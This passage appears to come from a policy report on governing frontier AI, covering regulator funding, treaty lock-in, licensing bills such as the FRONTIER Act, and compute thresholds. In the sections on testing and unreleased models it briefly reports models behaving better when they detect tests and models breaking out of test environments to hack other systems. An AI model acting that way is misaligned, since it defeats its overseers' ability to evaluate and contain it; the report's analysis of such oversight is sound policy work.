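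| Who pays | Leader's share of the budget | Rise in the others' bills if the leader leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty developers of equal size | 5% | 5% |
| The four developers above | 40% | 67% |
| Three, after the leader buys the smallest | 50% | 100% |
| Two, after the $20 billion developer stops training frontier models | 63% | 167% |

A leading developer would be very unlikely to leave New York to save $8 million, and the law would still cover models it deployed in the state. A regulator's financial dependence on a company is more dangerous when the company can choose its regulator. Before the 2008 crisis, the lender Washington Mutual supplied 12–15% of the revenue of the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, and could have switched to another regulator by changing its charter. Examiners found hundreds of serious problems at the bank but took no formal action to make it improve until 2008,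 the year it failed. AI developers would gain a similar option if Congress let them escape state oversight by registering with a milder federal agency.

How an office charges also affects its incentives. If it divides a fixed budget among developers, it loses nothing when it restricts one of them, because the others make up the difference. An office that charged only for approvals would lose money every time it refused one. A cap on each developer's bill, like the cap on reactor fees, would protect small companies but could create a gap in the budget when a large one left. If that company had been paying 40% of the budget, a reserve equal to one year's budget could cover the gap for two and a half years. Given what happened at the CFPB, a statute that created such a reserve should also forbid the office's head from using it as a reason to collect less.

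New York will fund the office that reads developers' reports through assessments on those developers. The state has limited one risk of this arrangement by leaving enforcement to the attorney general, whose lawyers can take developers to court and won't be paid from the assessments.

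## Treaty commitments as a lock on domestic policy

New York's legislature can rewrite the state's AI law, including its assessments, at any session. A national government that wants its rules to outlast its majority can promise other countries that it will keep them. A later government can still break the promise, but its treaty partners may object or retaliate. It usually has to give notice before withdrawing from the treaty, and under some treaties its own citizens can take it to court in the meantime.

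### Why governments tie their own hands

Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, argued that governments use treaties to "lock in" policies they expect their successors to attack. His main case was the negotiation of the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950. The strongest supporters of compulsory enforcement were new democracies such as Italy, which feared a return to tyranny. Britain and other long-established democracies sided with dictatorships against it. A stable democracy would have given up some control over its laws and gained little security in return.

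The convention became effective largely because individuals could bring complaints under it. When its court ruled against Britain's ban on gay people in the armed forces, the government immediately said it would comply. Lock-in explains later human rights treaties less well. Across a wider range of countries, outside influence seems to have mattered more than fear of a future government.

If Moravcsik is right, governments have the most reason to sign an AI treaty when they want strict rules now and expect their successors to depend on AI developers. A government that already prefers light regulation has no strict rules to lock in.

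Treaties do little to entrench policy in the United States, because they are harder to join than to leave. A president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to join one but can withdraw unilaterally. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to stop President Carter from ending a defense treaty with Taiwan. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, presidents have since ended dozens of treaties on their own. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the UN's climate framework convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. *Rejoining Treaties*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, accepts that presidents can leave treaties this way but argues that a later president can usually rejoin without a new Senate vote.

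Congress can also override a treaty within US law by passing a later statute. The statute that carries out a treaty is often more durable than the treaty itself, because a president can't repeal a statute alone.

### Do treaties change what governments do?

Countries that keep a treaty might have behaved the same way without it. The best-known dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, and they can't formally withdraw the promise. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

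von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the Fund mostly encouraged countries to sign once they had already removed their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. Von Stein's model allowed for differences that nobody had measured, such as political will, and suggested that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

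Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both attract willing governments and restrain them later. A government that means to comply may still be tempted to cheat in a crisis, but signing gives it a reputation to lose. They put von Stein's estimate at 13 points and traced most of the gap to technical choices, such as how each model handled the passage of time. They then matched 42 to 47 new signatories with similar countries that had not signed. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 43.

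Matching can't rule out unmeasured differences, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The selection problem would be worse for AI, because the countries most willing to sign a strict treaty may have no frontier developers to restrain.

### How often governments leave

UN records for 1945 to 2004 show 32,021 ratifications of multilateral treaties and 1,547 withdrawals, about one for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member. Many of the withdrawals were routine, as when a country left an old treaty after joining its replacement. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) counted only cases where one state left while others stayed bound, and found 572 such withdrawals and 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010.

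These counts have the same weakness as counts of surviving agencies. A government has little reason to leave a treaty that imposes no obligations, or one it can quietly ignore.

Schmidt also estimated that, in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it, while countries outside the treaty did not react in the same way. In the lobbying model above, this loss would raise the cost C of weakening a law, but probably by much less than tenfold.

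Notice periods can matter more if they run past an election. The Paris climate agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for its first three years, and withdrawal then took another year. President Trump announced the US exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and President Biden rejoined within four months. In 2025 only the one-year wait applied, so the second exit took effect with three years of Trump's term left. The notice period protected US membership for longer than US climate policy, because the agreement let each country set its own emissions target.

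### Ozone, atoms and landmines

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that refrigerators and spray cans once used. It originally required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

Members could move this quickly because the protocol's adjustment rule lets them tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change normally binds every member six months after official notice, without ratification, even those that opposed it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In the United States, a 1990 law required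 the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own schedule whenever the protocol's became stricter.

DuPont, the leading producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had long resisted regulation. In 1986 it came out in favor of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making the chemicals. DuPont was developing substitutes, and international limits would create a market for them while also binding its foreign rivals. CFCs were important to the economy, since by the industry's estimate Americans owned about $135 billion of equipment that relied on them, but manufacturers could switch to alternatives.

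The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. The others must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to make bombs. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while they were checking the material it declared. The IAEA drew up a stricter agreement in 1997, but each country had to accept it separately, and Iran never ratified it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In July 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

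The Ottawa convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel landmines. The first members to leave were Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia. They gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had never joined and was using mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine was also a member, but the convention doesn't let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention, which the text doesn't provide for. The strictest exit rule of the three treaties therefore failed when a member most wanted to leave. The convention still had a lasting effect in Finland, which had destroyed about a million mines and would have to replace them.

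| | Montreal Protocol | NPT safeguards | Ottawa convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before leaving | One year | Three months | Six months, or longer during a war |
| Main cost of leaving | Lost trade in the listed chemicals | Lost nuclear trade, and neighbors who may arm | Damage to reputation |
| Important states outside | None | India, Israel, Pakistan | Russia, China, United States |
| Way to tighten the rules | Vote that binds all members | New agreement with each state | Amendment that each state must accept |

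The length of notice explains little about why some of these treaties have held up better than others. The benefits of staying seem to matter more. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, so a producer that stayed out lost customers. Most NPT members are safer if their neighbors remain members too. The Ottawa convention restrained Russia's neighbors but not Russia. However, Montreal's members have never faced a shock like the invasion of Ukraine, so its better record may be partly due to luck.

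Cheating is also easier to detect under some treaties than others. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. A secret training run would leave no such trace in the atmosphere, although a large data center is hard to hide.

### Treaties that keep regulators out

Trade agreements can lock in limits on regulation as well as regulation itself. Article 19.16 of the 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars each government from demanding source code as a condition of selling or using software from another member country in its territory. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code.

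Under an exception in the article, regulators and courts can demand code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they protect it from disclosure. A Canadian regulator could therefore ask OpenAI for code after an accident. A rule requiring every foreign developer to submit its code before release would be much harder to defend. The agreement also has general exceptions, including one for measures a government considers necessary for its essential security, but a government that relied on them could still face pressure from trading partners.

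The clause leaves room for other kinds of oversight. A regulator can test a model's behavior without seeing any code, and it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as source code. The clause protects companies only from the governments of other member countries, so it mainly protects American developers from Canadian and Mexican regulators and doesn't stop the United States from inspecting them.

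In October 2023 the US government withdrew its own support for a similar rule on source code in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. The text that negotiators published in 2024 had no source-code clause.

Trade pressure can also constrain domestic policy without a treaty clause. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

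### AI treaties and proposals

No international agreement on AI safety directly binds a frontier developer today. The EU's AI Act binds developers, but it is ordinary legislation that the EU can amend.

The most developed treaty is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe, the 46-member organization behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But each government can either apply the convention's duties to companies or address the risks from companies through "other appropriate measures". The convention exempts national security and most research, creates no new court where citizens could enforce it, and lets a country leave on about three months' notice. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it.

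Proposals modeled on nuclear agreements go further. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested an international agency to monitor whether countries regulated frontier AI properly. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced AI chips. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledged that the plan would be much less compelling if developers learned to build frontier models with less computing power, and that it might take decades.

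An AI treaty could use access to chips to press countries to join, as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions. But this would put the least pressure on the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because American companies design the leading AI chips and China is building its own industry to escape foreign controls. The NPT has the same weakness, since the five recognized nuclear powers accept inspections of civilian sites only voluntarily. An AI treaty could end up constraining mainly countries without frontier developers.

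The United Nations has so far created forums for discussion. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the General Assembly established in August 2025. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for institutions that could set safeguards and standards, though he thought it was too late to ask for a pause. A framework convention usually starts with few firm duties and adds more later. The Montreal Protocol, for example, grew out of a framework convention that contained no limits on CFCs.

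Some AI developers have moved toward supporting a common limit, as DuPont did for CFCs in 1986. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier" so that safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea without working out details. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so a common limit could suit it better. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, while AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell for more capable models.

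The US government is the larger obstacle. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

Days later, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which planned the next exchange for November. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency, and the dialogue includes two countries that any serious AI treaty would need. But neither statement limits what a developer may train or release, or gives anyone the right to inspect it.

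## Proposals to license frontier AI

The most direct way to limit what developers may train or release is to make them get permission first. In 2023 several prominent people, including the head of OpenAI, wanted Congress to require this. The leading bills of 2026 would instead let developers release models without approval and give the government a way to stop them in an emergency.

### From a license to a testing program

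On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted models tested for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers. Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

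In a proposal published that July, Anderljung and colleagues thought a regulator would need safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. As one way to secure compliance, they considered requiring licenses to deploy frontier models and possibly to train them. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, released a short framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep a license, a company would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents.

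Congress did not act on the framework, and in 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that postponed the decision on licensing. According to ObjectSecurity, a software security company, the bill would bar developers from deploying certain advanced systems unless they complied with a Department of Energy testing program. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would later send Congress a plan for permanent rules, which should recommend "licensing requirements", according to the bill text on Congress.wiki. Congress would have to pass a second law before anyone could reject a model because of poor test results.

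By then Altman had changed position. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would affect the race with China, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The change fits the view that developers resist control more as they grow, but Cruz's question was leading, and Washington had also become less friendly to AI regulation since 2023.

### How approval would work for AI

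*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) outlines a possible approval system for AI that would cover only the largest projects. A developer would need the regulator's permission before starting a large training run and again before deploying the model. The regulator would continue to monitor the model after its release.

Licensing decisions before training and before deployment call for different evidence. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only the developer's plans, its security and its forecast of the model's capabilities. Before deployment the regulator can demand experiments on the model itself. The earlier decision matters because a regulator that first decides after the company has spent its money will find it hard to refuse, as with the Fermi reactor.

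Salvador saw several obstacles. Developers might deploy a model without permission, and nobody has settled how safe a model must be to pass. Experiments may be unreliable. The regulator would also need a quick way to approve harmless models, or the process would become too burdensome.

Carpenter and Ezell, who explained why drug approval has lasted, doubted that copying it directly would suit AI. An approved drug stays the same chemical, while a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. The company that deploys a model may not have trained it. Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for, and those harms mostly fall on the people who take the drug. Carpenter and Ezell thought that experience with milder rules and better tests might make approval more workable later.

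This advice conflicts with the case for acting early, because developers would keep growing while the regulator learned. A legislature could reduce the conflict by requiring licenses now, with modest conditions, and letting an agency make them stricter. Regulators' power over drug approval also started out weaker.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day.

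The bill divides developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a safety report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register |
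| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

The bill counts a company as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. Such a company would not count as large, so it would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. King recommends that meeting either test be enough.

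Under the bill, a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model without registering, which means filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is weaker than a license, because the statement covers little more than ownership and contact details, and the government has no grounds under the bill for rejecting a complete one. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

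The bill does require licenses for verifiers, the outside organizations that assess the largest developers. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license them after checking their methods and their independence from the industry. King traces the idea to the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who proposed in 2023 that governments set the goals of AI regulation and let licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

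Each very large developer would choose its own verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it recommended corrections, the developer would have two weeks to explain its planned response, and the verifier would then judge whether that was adequate. The bill sets no specific penalty for releasing a model after a bad report, though the Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections mandatory.

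Verifiers' standard could weaken as AI becomes more important to the economy. They must decide whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model worth $10 billion could pass with almost a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a model worth $100 billion could pass with almost a 10% chance. A more dangerous model could therefore pass with the same precautions if it was valuable enough.

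Another risk is that the system is never used. Developers don't have to hire a verifier until the under secretary has licensed one that can take a client, and they then have up to a year to do so. A government that disliked the system could keep the requirement from ever taking effect by licensing nobody. The bill gives the department 180 days to write the licensing rules, and someone might be able to sue if they are late, but it sets no deadline for granting the first license.

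### The emergency order

The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

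An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, and it has to justify the order.
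3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not easily evade it by building a close copy. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring up to 10 years in prison.

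The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending". On a literal reading, the secretary could act on a danger that exists today even if the disaster might be years away. The requirement of a single large incident is stricter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. A model that helped with thousands of small frauds, for example, would not qualify.

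The government would give up other powers in exchange for this one. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency order as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text applies this limit to the president too. If a future president used export-control law to stop a dangerous model, as the government did with two Anthropic models in June, the developer could argue in court that the FRONTIER Act forbade it.

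### The other drafts of 2026

Another House bill, proposed by Representative Ted Lieu, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

In September, Stan described a draft from Senate negotiators that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, who included Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. A few days earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold,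 2026) had reported that senators might introduce a bill as soon as the following week, but the negotiators had not yet published any text.

Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match those in the FRONTIER Act, but The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model.

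*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft AI bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic said its proposals were sensible and that it had advocated them since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company agreed to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism.

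On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican are still drafting. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and create "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would let states set stricter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override new state laws on several of the same subjects.

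All of these bills will die if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and restart the committee process. Party control is also changing, which should help the Democratic sponsors more than Obernolte, because the majority's committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. But most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them, so a Democratic majority could not pass a strict licensing law alone.

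### Would a license protect the leading companies?

Stigler's warning that industries use licenses to keep out rivals also applies to AI, because compliance costs take a larger share of small companies' budgets. Compliance that cost $20 million a year would total $60 million over three years, which is 6% of the AI spending of a developer that spent $1 billion in that time and 0.6% for one that spent $10 billion. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this problem by exempting newcomers from the most expensive duty.

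Tiers would help less under full approval. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so a regulator that took the danger seriously would have to examine both. It could charge newcomers less and set deadlines for its decisions, though the FDA's experience suggests that tight deadlines lead to mistakes.

### Are the tests good enough?

The value of a license depends on the quality of the tests behind it. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a blueprint for federal rules because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that did not yet exist. Models can also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. A government license based on weak tests could mislead customers and give the developer an excuse after an accident.

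A regulator can partly avoid this by judging what it already knows how to check, such as whether a company protects its models from theft or can shut them down quickly. The FRONTIER Act is more flexible, letting verifiers propose their own methods and requiring the under secretary to revoke a license if those methods become obsolete.

The verifiers' independence is a harder problem. King argues that no developer will want a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, but a thorough verifier may also be slow. If three verifiers served five very large developers, each would have only one or two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income or more. The bill tries to counter this by revoking a verifier's license if models it approved prove too dangerous. It also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over disasters, which may attract more verifiers but gives them less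 reason to be careful.

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations urged senators to have the government set the safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI 2026). Having the government assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund would better protect their independence.

### Free speech

Requiring approval before release also resembles censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state system in which a board had to approve films before theaters showed them. It held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must review any ban promptly. If judges treated a model's release as speech, a licensing law would need similar safeguards, and the FRONTIER Act's long delay before court review would be vulnerable to challenge. The bill does allow lawsuits claiming that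 the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a developer could immediately challenge a particular order on free-speech grounds.

Courts have given less protection to what software does than to what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function. A law that restricts a model because it helps people make weapons is therefore safer from a free-speech challenge than one that restricts a model because of the opinions in its output.

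### Competition with China

Altman's 2025 warning applies most strongly to full approval. If American developers were a year ahead of Chinese ones, a ten-month review like the FDA's would use up most of that lead. An emergency power causes no routine delay, which is probably one reason it attracts support from both parties. China also restricts its own developers. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register before offering many AI services to the public, though the rules mostly concern political content.

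Foreign models are harder to control than domestic ones. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", but a Chinese company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no American office through which regulators could fine it. Strict licensing could push some American customers towards such models.

### Models that never go on sale

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can profit from a product it doesn't sell, for example by using a model to write software or to design the next model. A model can also be dangerous before it is released. Jacobs's office pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing models after one such incident involving OpenAI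 and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

Salvador's training gate would address this directly. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use through the verifiers' assessments and the emergency order, and makes large developers send the government summaries of internal risks, normally every three months. But it requires a public safety report only when a developer offers a model to others. If companies use the best models only internally, the public could know very little about them.

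### Who could act, and how quickly

The proposals differ most in what happens if the government does nothing:

| Proposal | If the government does nothing | What it needs to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Salvador's approval system | The model stays off the market | No action beyond withholding approval |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | A developer that takes part in testing can deploy | A new law, if the only ground is a bad test result |
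| FRONTIER Act | The model goes on sale | An order from the commerce secretary |
| Senate draft | The model probably goes on sale | A government decision, on terms still under negotiation |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The model probably goes on sale | Emergency authority, with details to come |
| Anthropic's draft | The model goes on sale | A judge's order |

Salvador's system would create the strongest standing power, because even a weakened regulator could delay a model's release. The FRONTIER Act would also create a standing power that could be used quickly, but the secretary would have to choose to use it. Keeping a dangerous model off the market for a year would take about four final orders, each with a new finding, while the developer and its customers pressed the secretary to stop issuing them.

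Requiring the government to go to a judge first would help protect developers from a president who used an emergency power to punish them, which they might reasonably fear after what the FCC did to ABC. A developer that earned $40 billion a year would lose almost $5 billion if a provisional order stopped all its sales for the full 45 days. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but they would need evidence that may be in the developer's hands, and they might hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals and banks used every day. A statute could let an order take effect immediately and require a judge to review it within, say, a week.

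The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so the FRONTIER Act would make one agency responsible for both promotion and safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission was. The president can also fire the commerce secretary at will. If the secretary refused to act, no other federal official could stop a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

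## Fixed thresholds or delegated rulemaking

A legislature that lets a regulator license or stop AI models can write the threshold for using that power into the statute as a number. A regulator who sympathizes with the industry then can't relax the threshold, but it goes out of date unless the legislature votes to change it. The alternative is delegated rulemaking, in which an agency sets the number. The agency can keep pace with the technology, but it can also loosen the rules or neglect to update them.

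### A strict rule that measurement overtook

The Delaney clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, left regulators almost no discretion. It banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists at the time usually measured such substances in parts per million. Within a few decades they could detect parts per billion, so the ban came to cover traces that posed almost no danger.

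Regulators tried to make exceptions. The FDA approved a cosmetics dye, Orange No. 17, after estimating its lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that a matching clause for dyes allowed no exception for tiny risks. The same year, the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* warned that the food clause could make food less safe by keeping out new pesticides that were less dangerous than the old ones still in use.

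In 1992 another court stopped the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from ignoring trivial risks from pesticides in processed food. Farmers and manufacturers now stood to lose many products, and in 1996 Congress removed pesticides from the clause. In exchange, environmental groups won a single health standard for raw and processed food, with extra protection for children.

The clause still covers other additives, but even an absolute rule needs an agency to apply it. The FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because it caused tumors in rats, but did not revoke its approval for use in food until January 2025, in response to a petition.

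Better measurement made the Delaney clause stricter, so the industry had to persuade Congress to change it and had to accept a compromise. But a compute threshold becomes less strict over time, so AI developers benefit from delays in updating it.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^26/27, or about 3.7×10^24, after three years. A model built then with the same capability would be just as dangerous but far below the threshold.

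The threefold figure is close to a published estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, the model would need 4.4×10^24 FLOP after three years. The paper's plausible range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives 6.8×10^23 to 1.7×10^25 FLOP. The model would stay above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 only at the slow end of that range.

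The estimate predates most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI's first such model, o1, performed better the more computation it used while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at math and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

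The same threshold can also cover too much. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier by then. A small agency could spend its time on them while a more efficient and more dangerous model fell below the threshold.

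Outsiders also struggle to check which developers have exceeded the threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier, was not among them. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but they don't specify whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A developer near the threshold could use these gaps to stay under it.

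### Who can change the number

| Law or proposal | Compute trigger (FLOP) | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, in either direction |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | State legislature only |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 | Commerce Department can raise it; only Congress can lower it |
| Federal voluntary scheme of June 2026 | None in the order | Director of the National Security Agency decides coverage |

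The EU has the most flexible system. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can amend the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's capabilities and how many businesses use it. The criterion of business use makes this one of the few triggers tied directly to economic dependence.

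American banking law shows how a designation power can fall out of use. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of regulators put individual non-bank companies under Federal Reserve supervision if their failure could threaten the financial system. The council designated four: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife got a court to overturn its designation in 2016, and by October 2018 the council had released the other three, which left no company designated even though the council's power was intact. GE Capital had a good case for release because it had sold most of its lending business.

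California came close to delegating its threshold. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts of the next bill gave similar power to the attorney general. The version that passed, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

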